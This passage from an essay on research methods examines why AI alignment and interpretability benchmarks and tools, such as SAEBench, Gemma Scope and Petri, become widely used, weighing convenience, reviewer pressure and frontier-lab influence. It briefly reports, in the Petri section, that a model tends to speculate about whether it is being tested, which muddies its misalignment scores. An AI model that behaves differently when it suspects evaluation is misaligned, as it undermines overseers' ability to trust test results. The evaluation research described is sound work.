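The model treats cost as a single number, but researchers have to make many things fit together before a project is possible. In *Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), the sociologist Joan Fujimura describes a problem as do-able when scientists can align three levels of work: the tasks in an experiment, the laboratory's staff and equipment, and the wider world of colleagues and funders whose support the laboratory needs. Even an important question tends to stay unanswered if it fails at one of these levels.

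Fujimura later used this idea to explain why so many laboratories took up the genetics of cancer in the 1980s. *Crafting Science* (1992) describes a "standardised package" that combined a theory with a set of tools. The theory was that certain normal genes can cause cancer when altered. The tools were techniques for cutting, copying and recombining DNA, which had become routine enough for laboratories to adopt without having to develop their own. A laboratory that took up the package could quickly find problems it could solve, and its results gave other laboratories more to build on.

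SAEs also combine a theory with a set of tools. The theory is that a model's activations are combinations of a few directions, each of which represents something meaningful. The tools are Gemma Scope, SAELens and Neuronpedia. A student can start working with them within a day, but every experiment then more or less assumes the theory. This makes adoption harder to interpret than in the simple model. Researchers may come to accept a theory because its tools are convenient, and if asked later, they will sincerely say they agree with it.

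The comparison has limits. Cancer researchers could tell whether their tools worked by seeing whether a gene they inserted into a cell changed it. Users of SAEs have no equally direct check.

### The models that interpretability researchers study

If cost shapes research, interpretability papers should favour small or old models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked for this pattern. They began with the 411 works cited in a survey of the field and kept the 184 papers that ran experiments on the internals of open transformer models, the standard type of language model. They recorded the largest model studied in each paper and compared these models with those that developers released publicly in the same period.

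In 2019–2020 the median public model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure were part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory to run, so it has to be spread over several machines.

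These figures fit the convenience explanation but don't prove it. The ratio can rise because developers release bigger models, even if researchers are also moving to bigger ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were presenting a service that gives researchers remote access to large models, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Small models also have scientific advantages. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) criticizes how much research still uses simplified tasks and small models, but says these are valuable as controlled settings.

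The survey is out of date, because its papers stop in 2024 and free SAEs have since appeared for much larger models. Both Gemma Scope suites include SAEs for a model with 27 billion parameters, and Llama Scope, which is also free, covers a Llama model with 8 billion. If convenience matters as much as defenders of this view think, we would expect SAE studies to concentrate on models with such suites, even where another model would suit the question equally well.

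*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a newer and narrower review, covers 337 articles on what language models know about syntax, with a cut-off of July 2025. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. Graichen and colleagues think this is probably because BERT performed well, suited many research questions and was available early, which is the only one of the three reasons that concerns convenience.

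The same review found that only 42 of the 337 articles used a benchmark. Of those, 29 used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Like the users of Gemma Scope, these researchers converged much more on a model than on a test.

### Whether good tools become cheap because they are good

One objection to this view is that tools may become available because experts already think well of the ideas behind them. Availability and use would then be correlated even if convenience had no effect of its own. People don't spend a fifth of GPT-3's training compute on a free tool for an idea they consider worthless. Google DeepMind presented Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of work using SAEs, so researchers' interest came before the release.

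This is partly right, but the builders thought only that SAEs were worth investigating, which is much weaker than thinking that they give correct results. Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs an immature technique in 2024 and listed checking whether they work among the problems that still needed research. The technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 repeats the earlier warning that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. The decision that SAEs were worth investigating was also the judgement of one team, and later downloads don't count as further independent judgements. The laboratory that makes the free tools also decides which model gets them.

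Convenience and scientific merit can also be hard to distinguish as reasons for adoption. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* repeated its main analysis on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters to see whether the results depended on size. This was practical because Gemma Scope 2 covers all three. A researcher who chose the suite for that coverage would be choosing it for both convenience and merit.

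Separating the two requires cases in which a research material became easier to get for reasons unrelated to its quality, and biology has provided some.

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied a large American biological resource centre, the American Type Culture Collection, in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011). Biological resource centres authenticate and store living materials, such as cell lines, and supply them to other laboratories. Furman and Stern looked at collections that had moved there from individual institutions because of events such as a change in funding or a scientist's change of job. They compared citations to the papers that had originally described the materials, before and after the move, with citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved.

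Citations to the papers rose after the transfer, relative to the comparison group. The papers and the original discoveries hadn't changed, so their importance can't explain the rise. Furman and Stern could also separate this effect from selection, the tendency of resource centres to hold materials from important papers. But besides making materials easier to get, a centre certifies that a cell line is correctly labelled, and some of the new users may have come because they trusted the material more. Gemma Scope comes with published test scores but no comparable guarantee that its features are real.

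In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues studied what happened when academics gained easier access to engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two important technologies, one for producing mice prone to cancer and another, Cre-lox, for switching off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont's licence terms put many academics off. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the company that made it much easier for academics to use and share these mice. Murray and colleagues compared citations to papers describing the affected mice with citations to papers describing other laboratory mice, before and after the agreements.

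Follow-on research increased significantly, mostly through new lines of research. Scientists and institutions that had not worked with a given mouse before began using it to study different topics. Easier access therefore widened the range of research, whereas people who explain adoption by convenience often describe a narrowing.

Both studies measure citations, which overstate use, and both concern materials rather than tests. Researchers can choose their own experiments with materials such as lab mice or Gemma Scope, but making a benchmark such as AxBench cheaper would more probably lead them all to run the same one.

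Free models can narrow the range of models a field studies while widening the range of methods it uses. The articles Graichen and colleagues reviewed relied heavily on BERT, yet the 140 that examined a model's internal mechanisms used a healthy variety of methods, more than 80 in all. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) explains why relying on a small set of models is a problem. Most available models exist because they served some research or commercial purpose, so they aren't a representative sample of the models developers could build. Many groups can reach the same result on Gemma by different methods without learning whether it holds for other models.

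## The view that adoption reflects what reviewers expect

Researchers sometimes run a benchmark that they neither trust nor find convenient. A doctoral student who doubts SAEBench may still spend a week on it before a conference deadline, because a reviewer might recommend rejecting a paper without its scores. According to the reviewer explanation, much of a benchmark's popularity comes from decisions like this one.

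Reviewers at the large conferences have power over authors. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted about 32% of its submissions in 2025, and most papers had four reviewers. A single complaint about a missing comparison can matter a lot to a borderline paper.

### How a request becomes a requirement

Suppose one group tests a new SAE design on a benchmark and publishes the scores. A reviewer of the next group's paper remembers those scores and asks for the same test, since this is the easiest way to compare the two designs. The second group adds it. A third group reads both papers and runs the test before submitting, to avoid the same request. Students who join the field later copy the results tables in published papers without knowing that a reviewer asked for the test. By then a paper without the test looks incomplete, even though nobody decided to make it compulsory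 and the first reviewer may have wanted only one comparison.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues at Google and DeepMind described this process in machine learning generally in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). The "lottery" is the idea that a method can look superior because of factors other than its quality, such as which tests the field happens to use. Reviewers often complain that authors left out a particular dataset, so authors drift towards safe choices, and using a certain benchmark becomes "almost an unspoken rule".

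Dehghani and colleagues' main example is GLUE, a collection of eight datasets for testing language understanding. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. Seven of its eight tasks ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits some model designs better than others. This finding doesn't show that reviewers caused the uniformity, because the researchers may have thought GLUE was a good test. The sample also leaves out any paper that skipped GLUE and was ignored as a result.

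The choice of test can determine which method wins. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 models on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, using different selections from its eight tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Reviewers who insist on one selection therefore also favour some methods, whether or not they mean to.

Faulty tests can also survive this way. In the SNLI dataset, a model judges how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Researchers found that a model could often guess the answer after reading only one of them. Yet authors in that area came to see SNLI as mandatory, and an author who dropped it would have had to explain why to each new set of reviewers.

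### Which requests are reasonable

Reviewers do need some common basis for comparison, and Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench partly to provide one. Many interpretability papers, for example, report autointerpretability scores, for which one language model describes what an SAE feature responds to and another grades the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the details of this procedure across four metrics and two models, and found that these details account for most of the variation in the scores. Two groups that use different procedures can't compare their scores, so a reviewer has good reason to ask them to use the same one.

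That doesn't justify asking for whichever test is most familiar. A reviewer who wants the full set of SAEBench scores is asking for two that Chanin advises researchers not to use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, describes a wider form of this habit, in which researchers have to show results on dominant benchmarks even when a more specialised test would suit their work better.

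ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), tells reviewers to treat a missing experiment as a reason to reject a paper only if the paper's claim depends on it, and to explain why it does. Reviewers should present any other experiment as a suggestion. The same rule applies to comparisons with closed commercial models. Authors can report reviewers who ignore it.

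By this standard, authors who claim their SAE separates concepts better than earlier designs should report a shared measure of separation, but those who use an existing SAE to study how a model adds numbers don't need to report a SAEBench score. ACL Rolling Review also tells reviewers that state-of-the-art results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution. Common practice is stricter, and Freiesleben and Zezulka repeat Hardt's description of beating the state of the art as the "iron rule" of machine learning.

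Pressure from reviewers can spread good tests as well as bad ones, so the fact that reviewers drove a test's adoption is not evidence that the test is poor. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) shows that high average autointerpretability scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned. It recommends that researchers routinely run the same evaluation on a randomised model as a control. If reviewers began to demand this control, authors would adopt it for fear of rejection, and the field would benefit.

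### What reviewers ask for

The best evidence on what reviewers actually request comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025, and used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed for a sample of 4,000 papers. When reviewers criticised experiments, their most common complaints included weak or missing baselines (the rival methods a paper compares its own with) and too few datasets. Criticism of experiments was the second-strongest predictor of a review's score, after criticism of novelty.

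Authors have good reason to give reviewers what they ask for. In 2025, ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose after the authors replied to the reviews, compared with 8% of those whose score didn't change. Replies that offered evidence tended to go with higher scores. Kargaran and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and better papers are probably easier to defend. But an author who sees these figures would find it hard to refuse a reviewer's request for another experiment.

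Some of these requests are poorly justified. In *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts label 500 passages from NLP reviews written in 2022. The most common kind of "lazy thinking" was asking for extra experiments without a proper reason. A language model had already picked out passages that looked lazy, so we can't use the result to estimate what share of all requests are unjustified. Lazy shortcuts of every kind made up 24.3% of the issues that authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023, a leading NLP conference.

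The pressure could grow if reviewers rely more on language models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that complaints about weak baseline comparisons were particularly common in reviews written by models, whereas human reviewers were more likely to ask about computing costs. Doubts about the validity of benchmarks also recurred in the reviews it examined, so reviewers can push authors away from a bad test too.

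This evidence makes the reviewer explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that reviewers made any particular alignment benchmark popular. A reviewer who complains about a missing baseline wants a comparison with another method rather than another benchmark, and one who complains about "too few datasets" may not name any. Somebody could search ICLR's public reviews of interpretability papers for requests for SAEBench or AxBench, but a low count would be hard to interpret. It could mean that reviewers don't press for these benchmarks, or that authors already run them to satisfy reviewers. It would be more informative to compare the versions of each paper from before and after review, which ICLR's reviewing site keeps, and count how often authors added a benchmark because a reviewer had asked for it.

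### What benchmark-centred review discourages

Reviewers' expectations may also affect research that never reaches them. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers with an unusual idea must both explain it and compete on metrics that suit existing methods, which have had years of tuning. Neural machine translation, for example, existed in an early form in 1997, but older statistical methods dominated until better hardware and more data allowed neural systems to win on the usual benchmarks. Researchers who expect to do worse in that comparison may give up before they submit, and a study of reviews would miss their work.

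Lotfi and colleagues think the danger is greater in alignment. Decades of experience suggest that higher scores on capability tests go with real progress, but nobody has established this for tests of safety or interpretability. If reviewers require scores on these tests anyway, researchers may get very good at raising them without making systems safer or more interpretable.

They also point out that hurried reviewers give too much weight to whatever is easy to check, such as a benchmark score. Having several reviewers doesn't help much if they all do this. Suppose each reviewer's rating is typically off by one point. If the errors of four reviewers are independent, their average is typically off by only half a point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because all four rely on the same score, the average is typically off by

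√((1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4) ≈ 0.92

points, so four reviews are barely more accurate than one.

Lotfi and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing as evidence about reviewers. For example, the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, didn't claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, so reviewers were able to accept a paper without that claim. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and defend their case by comparing it to protecting species whose future value is unknown. That is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't show how much benchmark use is due to reviewers.

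One of their proposals could help supply an estimate. They suggest that conferences rank papers separately by criteria such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. If a conference tried this and authors aiming for the novelty list stopped running the usual tests, that would be good evidence that they had been running them for reviewers.

### Pluralistic ignorance

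The reviewer explanation is distinct from the agreement explanation, even though reviewers and authors are mostly the same people. Reviewers might ask for a test that few researchers think is good, because people can enforce a norm that few of them believe in. This can happen under pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately doubt a norm but think that the others accept it.

Imagine a field of 100 researchers who review one another's papers. Ten think a certain test is good and 90 doubt it, but everybody believes that 60 think it is good. Each paper has four reviewers, and any reviewer who believes in the test will object if it is missing. Running the test costs an author one unit of effort and dealing with an objection costs two, so it makes sense to run the test if the chance of an objection is above 50%. Authors estimate that chance as

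1 − (1 − 0.6)⁴ ≈ 97%

whereas the true figure is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ ≈ 34%

All 100 therefore run the test, although the 90 doubters would skip it if they knew what their colleagues thought. Newcomers see the test in every paper and conclude that nearly everyone believes in it, so the mistake persists. If doubters also ask for the test when they review, because they assume the field expects it, then even an author who learns what everyone privately thinks can't safely leave it out.

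A determined minority can produce the same result even if nobody misjudges what their colleagues think. With 16 believers instead of ten, the true chance of an objection is just over 50%, so it makes sense for everyone to run the test even if they all know that the other 84 doubt it. To tell these two cases apart, a survey would have to ask researchers both what they think of a test and what they expect their colleagues to think.

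Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked questions of this kind in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* and analysed the answers of 327 NLP researchers. Among those who took a side, 88% agreed that the field focused too much on optimising benchmark performance, but respondents predicted on average that only 65% would agree.

This is only a partial case of pluralistic ignorance, since respondents correctly expected the critics to be in the majority. They were also asked about benchmark-chasing in general, which someone can dislike while thinking a particular test is fair. The survey is from 2022 and reached about 5% of eligible researchers. It found a clearer case on scale, where only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents predicted that 47% would.

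Alignment researchers seem to know one another's views better on some subjects than on others. About 125 of them answered a 2024 survey that AE Studio reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. They accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, but wrongly thought that most colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years. The survey didn't ask about benchmarks, but opinions about them are probably more like opinions about research directions than like forecasts. If so, the survey is weak evidence against pluralistic ignorance about alignment benchmarks.

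### Research that skips formal review

Much alignment research appears without formal review, on forums such as LessWrong or on laboratories' own websites. If researchers run a benchmark mainly to satisfy reviewers, they should use it less in this work than in papers they submit for review. A test of this should compare work by the same authors, because their opinion of the benchmark and their access to computing power should be similar in both settings.

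Even then, a difference could have other causes. Forum posts are often shorter and less finished than papers, so authors may leave out a slow test to save time. Some posts are also early versions of papers the authors plan to submit, and these may already include whatever reviewers will want. A fair comparison would use finished pieces of similar scope, some written for a conference and some never meant for one.

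The studies of reviewing can't be used to make this comparison or to estimate the size of any difference. Kargaran et al. and Purkayastha et al. looked only at reviews of submitted papers, and AE Studio reached researchers through forums but did not ask which tests they run.

Defenders of the reviewer explanation could also explain a finding of no difference by arguing that forum readers enforce norms too. A commenter can ask why the author didn't run the usual benchmark, and other readers can vote the post down. Similarly, Dehghani and colleagues suggested that the same bias may affect how the public receives a paper, whether or not it was peer reviewed.

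The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it changes the explanation from what reviewers expect to what readers in general expect. Unlike forum readers, who can't stop a post from appearing, a disappointed reviewer can help keep a paper out of a conference. If that power matters, we would expect authors to use the benchmark at least somewhat less in forum posts than in conference papers. If they use it just as much in both, they are probably responding to readers in general, and changing conference review rules would do little to change which tests they run.

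## The view that adoption reflects the influence of a few laboratories

Frontier labs train the models that alignment researchers most want to understand, and they give away some of the field's main tools. According to the lab-influence explanation, this gives them a lot of influence over which evaluations other people use. A lab has influenced a researcher's choice if the researcher would have chosen differently had the lab acted differently. Using the same test isn't enough to show influence, since the lab and the researcher may have picked it for the same good reason.

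A lab could influence benchmark adoption by releasing tools, publishing papers that others imitate, restricting access to its models, choosing which tests to report, hiring researchers or funding them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these channels than for others.

### Free tools and much-cited papers

A free tool makes one line of research cheaper to pursue. Gemma Scope was expensive to make, and Google DeepMind chose to spend the money on SAEs for its own models rather than on a different method or another company's model. When Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, it also said it hoped people would use it for work such as auditing AI agents and developing defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

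The release would count as influence if it led researchers to use SAEs instead of another method, or to study Gemma instead of another model. It could do either without changing their conclusions. Several groups that used the first Gemma Scope later reported that SAEs do worse than simpler methods.

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is closer to being a benchmark. It tests how models behave in long conversations that another model generates. In the first published comparison, Anthropic found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", partly because it had only 111 scenarios. It also warned that Sonnet 4.5 tends to speculate about whether it is being tested, which makes its score harder to interpret. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and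 named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among the tool's users.

A company that designs a test and then comes first on it has a conflict of interest. Petri has some safeguards against this. The code is public, so rivals can inspect the scenarios and write their own, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 3 was among the worst models on one of the published scores. In May 2026 Anthropic also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. The UK institute, an outside body, has adopted Petri, but its own experts may simply have judged the tool to be good.

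Labs can also influence others through prestige, if researchers copy a test because of the name on the paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic's averaged 131 and OpenAI's averaged 278.

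The pattern also holds for research on safety and reliability, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. When Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead of citations, Google DeepMind kept its lead, but Anthropic and OpenAI lost most of theirs.

Researchers pay a lot of attention to what the labs publish, but prestige is only one possible reason. Labs can afford larger experiments, and they may publish only their more interesting results. A better check would compare benchmarks of similar quality from different kinds of institution. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examines institutional affiliation as one possible factor in the adoption of safety benchmarks.

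Strauss and colleagues also report that academics have kept working on ethics and bias even though company research on these topics has faded. This counts against a strong version of the lab-influence explanation, because if labs set the agenda for everyone, university researchers should have lost interest too.

### Closed models and model reports

Companies can also shape research by deciding what outsiders may see. Strauss and colleagues list information that companies withhold, including logs of conversations with users, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. When academics get special access through a partnership, the company typically has to approve what they publish.

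Restricted access probably often leads researchers to run a different test than they would with fuller access. To use an SAE or a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations), researchers need the model's activations, which companies don't normally provide for closed models. Outsiders therefore apply these methods to open models such as Gemma. Petri needs only a model's answers, so Anthropic could run its whole comparison, including the tests of competitors' models, through public interfaces.

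Outsiders who want to study the most capable closed models mostly have to test behaviour, because the labs restrict access to the models' internal workings. The popularity of behavioural tests for these models is therefore poor evidence that researchers think such tests are better than tests of internal workings. By restricting access, the labs influence which tests researchers use, even if nobody at the labs intended it.

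Labs also choose which results to publish when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 1,493 results that developers had reported about the social impacts of their own models, such as bias and environmental harm, and found that 87% appeared at the model's release. Developers are therefore unlikely to report a test later if they leave it out of the release report.

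Release reports influence adoption if outsiders take up a test because it appears in them. This has happened with tests of capability. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose some of the benchmarks it audited by taking every one cited in at least two of five recent release reports. The reports came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. The researchers assumed that the developers had chosen these benchmarks independently and regarded them as important evidence of capability.

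The assumption of independence is doubtful. A company that wants to show that its model beats a rival's has to report the tests that the rival reported. Five companies could therefore report the same tests after only one of them had thought carefully about which to use. Published scores also influence what developers work on by giving them a target. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harder Than the Task* that labs can make something a priority once they can measure it.

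The evidence is thinner for alignment tests. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri is Anthropic's own tool, so this doesn't show adoption by others. It would be a case of influence if rival developers began to report Petri scores because Anthropic does.

### Hiring and funding

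Hiring influences adoption if students who hope to work at a frontier lab run an evaluation its staff use, which they would otherwise have skipped, to improve their chances of getting a job. Some fellowship programmes in alignment pair newcomers with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Strauss and colleagues note that academic experts constantly move to corporate labs and back. But mentors also teach newcomers how to judge a test, and a published paper doesn't show whether its author was persuaded of the test's merits or wanted a job. Hiring has the least direct evidence of all the channels.

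Funding is easier to trace because researchers usually acknowledge it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) studied the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

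These figures may understate companies' role, because they leave out papers whose authors didn't acknowledge company funding and much of the work that companies publish on their own websites. The difference in citations is only a correlation. Companies may be good at picking researchers who would have written influential papers anyway.

MIB, the interpretability benchmark discussed earlier, is a concrete case. Mueller and colleagues state which of their 23 authors each funder supported:

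| Kind of funder | Funders | Authors supported |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | Open Philanthropy, AI Safety Support, the Azrieli Foundation, and the Zuckerman and Ariane de Rothschild programmes | 9 |
| Public | European Research Council; armasuisse, a Swiss defence agency | 2 |
| Company | OpenAI, Google, Apple | 3 |

Twelve authors had support from at least one of these sources. Yonatan Belinkov, whom the paper credits with the idea for the benchmark, is in all three rows. He received a gift from Google and money from Open Philanthropy, the Azrieli Foundation and the European Research Council. The authors also thank Neel Nanda, one of the creators of Gemma Scope, for discussing ideas with them early on.

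Google funded the person who conceived MIB, and a Google DeepMind researcher commented on the early plans, which could suggest lab influence. But MIB found that the SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope were no better than a model's ordinary neurons, so Google's funding didn't secure a flattering result. If any funder had unusual influence, it was more likely Open Philanthropy, which supported four authors, more than the three companies combined. Mueller and colleagues also state that the opinions in the paper are their own and not their funders'.

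Funding doesn't prove that the funder directed the research. Funders look for people who already want to do the work that the funder values, so the grant may not have changed anyone's plans. Some funding also supports a person rather than a project. A doctoral fellowship from Apple, for example, pays a student who may work on several papers, and it need not specify a benchmark for any of them.

The best evidence that funders direct researchers' choice of benchmarks would be a grant agreement that required a particular test, or a research plan that changed after the money arrived. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it would also help, because the two groups should have had similar plans beforehand.

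However, a funder can influence a field without changing anyone's plans. If a company pays only for interpretability research, more interpretability researchers will be able to stay in the field and their benchmarks will have more users, even if each researcher chooses benchmarks independently.

### Who makes the most-used datasets

The best-known evidence that a few institutions dominate benchmarking is about machine learning as a whole, and it predates most current alignment benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results created by Facebook's AI researchers and filled mostly by volunteers. The catalogue covered 59% of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, but those papers had received 89% of the citations.

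Koch and colleagues first measured how evenly the papers on a given task, such as face recognition, were spread across datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If there are *n* datasets, papers have used dataset *i* a total of *xᵢ* times, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often. With only a few datasets, it can't reach 1 even when a single dataset gets all the uses, so Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets.

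Suppose papers on a task have used four datasets, with counts of 1, 2, 5 and 12 and an average of 5. The differences within the six pairs of counts are 1, 4, 11, 3, 10 and 7, which add up to 36. The formula counts each pair twice, so the top of the fraction is 72 and the bottom is 2 × 16 × 5 = 160. This gives 0.45, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.60.

The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60, so a typical task was about as concentrated as this example, in which one dataset gets 60% of the uses, though other patterns can produce the same score. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in natural language processing, the field closest to today's work on language models.

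They then traced where the datasets came from, crediting each one to its last author's institution. Across 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets, more than half were of datasets introduced by twelve institutions. The Gini coefficient across institutions had risen to over 0.80.

Many of the institutions were universities, though arguments about corporate power often start from this finding. When Koch and colleagues repeated the analysis with a looser definition of use, nine institutions accounted for more than half of the total. They were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Only three are companies, and Google is the only one with a frontier lab that appears often in alignment research. The method also credits each joint project to only one institution, and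 one very popular dataset could put an institution on the list.

Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks allow elite institutions to shape a field's agenda, but say that proving this was beyond the scope of their study. They also give more benign reasons for concentration. Large datasets are expensive, some require data that only a few institutions have, and researchers need to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to judge its quality.

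In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used the same catalogue to compare 20 heavily used datasets with 20 rarely used ones. Ten of the heavily used datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with four of the rarely used ones. The sample is small, and this was one of seven characteristics they tested, so chance could explain some of the difference. They had expected this result, reasoning that researchers at top institutions design more useful datasets and that their names attract attention. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

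*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) linked language model benchmarks from a public registry to their authors and institutions. Google had the most links, Microsoft was second and OpenAI was tenth. Six of the top ten institutions were universities. Two of the ten best-connected benchmarks were alignment datasets from Anthropic, one on attempts to provoke harmful answers and one on whether models are helpful, honest and harmless.

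Links are a poor measure of adoption because a benchmark gets one for each of its authors, so a project with hundreds of contributors will rank highly even if few other people use it. BIG-bench, a very large collaborative benchmark, came first, with links to 18.8% of everything in the network.

Cebrian and colleagues also calculated a score from citations and GitHub stars, and concluded that three institutions held nearly half of the total, with 31% for the largest alone. That share is hard to reconcile with their concentration index of 0.042, which is the sum of the squares of all the institutions' shares, because a 31% share alone would make the index at least 0.096. They also report a Gini coefficient of 0.89 in the text but 0.675 in a table of robustness checks. Influence over benchmarks is probably concentrated, but these figures don't establish by how much. Cebrian and colleagues found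 no significant change in concentration over time.

Their simulation is more useful for judging what we can infer from concentration. Simulated researchers arrive one at a time and usually pick an existing benchmark, strongly preferring popular ones. Before any penalty for overuse is applied, they are eight times as likely to choose a benchmark with four times as much past use as another. When new benchmarks almost never appear, one benchmark comes to dominate. The simulation contains no laboratories, money or jobs, so a field can concentrate on one benchmark even if no institution has any special influence.

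### Whether labs are better informed

Defenders of the labs can accept that other researchers follow them and argue that this is sensible. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to figures from the annual AI Index report cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their staff see the most capable models months before anyone else and have usage logs and incident reports that outsiders lack. If lab staff say that a certain kind of deception is becoming common and publish a test for it, outsiders who adopt the test are acting on better information than they could gather alone.

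Lab influence doesn't necessarily make adoption worthless as evidence, but it does change how much each additional user adds. Suppose a new test is equally likely to be good or bad, and a lab's experts judge such tests correctly 80% of the time, while an outsider does so 60% of the time. If the lab approves the test, the chance that it is good rises to 80%. If 100 outsiders then adopt it purely because the lab did, the chance is still 80%, because none of them has added a judgement.

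If there is no lab, and four outsiders judge the test independently and all approve it, the chance that it is good is about 84%. If ten do, the chance is about 98%. The lab's opinion is better evidence than any one outsider's, but a fairly small number of independent opinions can be better evidence than the opinions of a lab and a hundred followers.

The argument is also stronger for some tests than for others. Early access to a model helps a lab decide which behaviours to test for. It helps less in deciding whether an SAE's features are real, since even the people who trained the model can't check them. Labs have commercial interests in how their models score. They can also change their minds, as Google DeepMind did when it cut back its research on SAEs, and researchers can then see whether others follow.

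Responding to a subsidy is different from deferring to experts. A researcher who uses Gemma Scope because it is free may have no opinion about Google DeepMind's judgement. That choice is weak evidence of the tool's quality because the tool cost so little, but each such user has at least made a separate decision.

Career pressure is the influence that most weakens adoption as evidence of agreement. Someone who runs a test to impress a future employer may think it is worthless, so their use of it shows only what they believe the employer likes. If the employer likes the test for good reasons, that preference is informative, but it is still one lab's opinion, however many applicants act on it. Career pressure may also discourage people from publishing criticism, which would make a test look better than it is. The critical papers about SAEs suggest that some researchers publish criticism anyway,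 but they can't show how many others decided not to.

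## Why usage counts alone cannot separate the explanations

The number of papers that use a benchmark looks much the same whether agreement, convenience, reviewers or a lab made it popular. The count is still evidence, but how strong it is depends on how likely the benchmark was to become popular anyway.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds of agreement after seeing wide use = odds beforehand × P(wide use | agreement) / P(wide use | no agreement)

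The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable wide use is if researchers agree that the test is good than if they don't.

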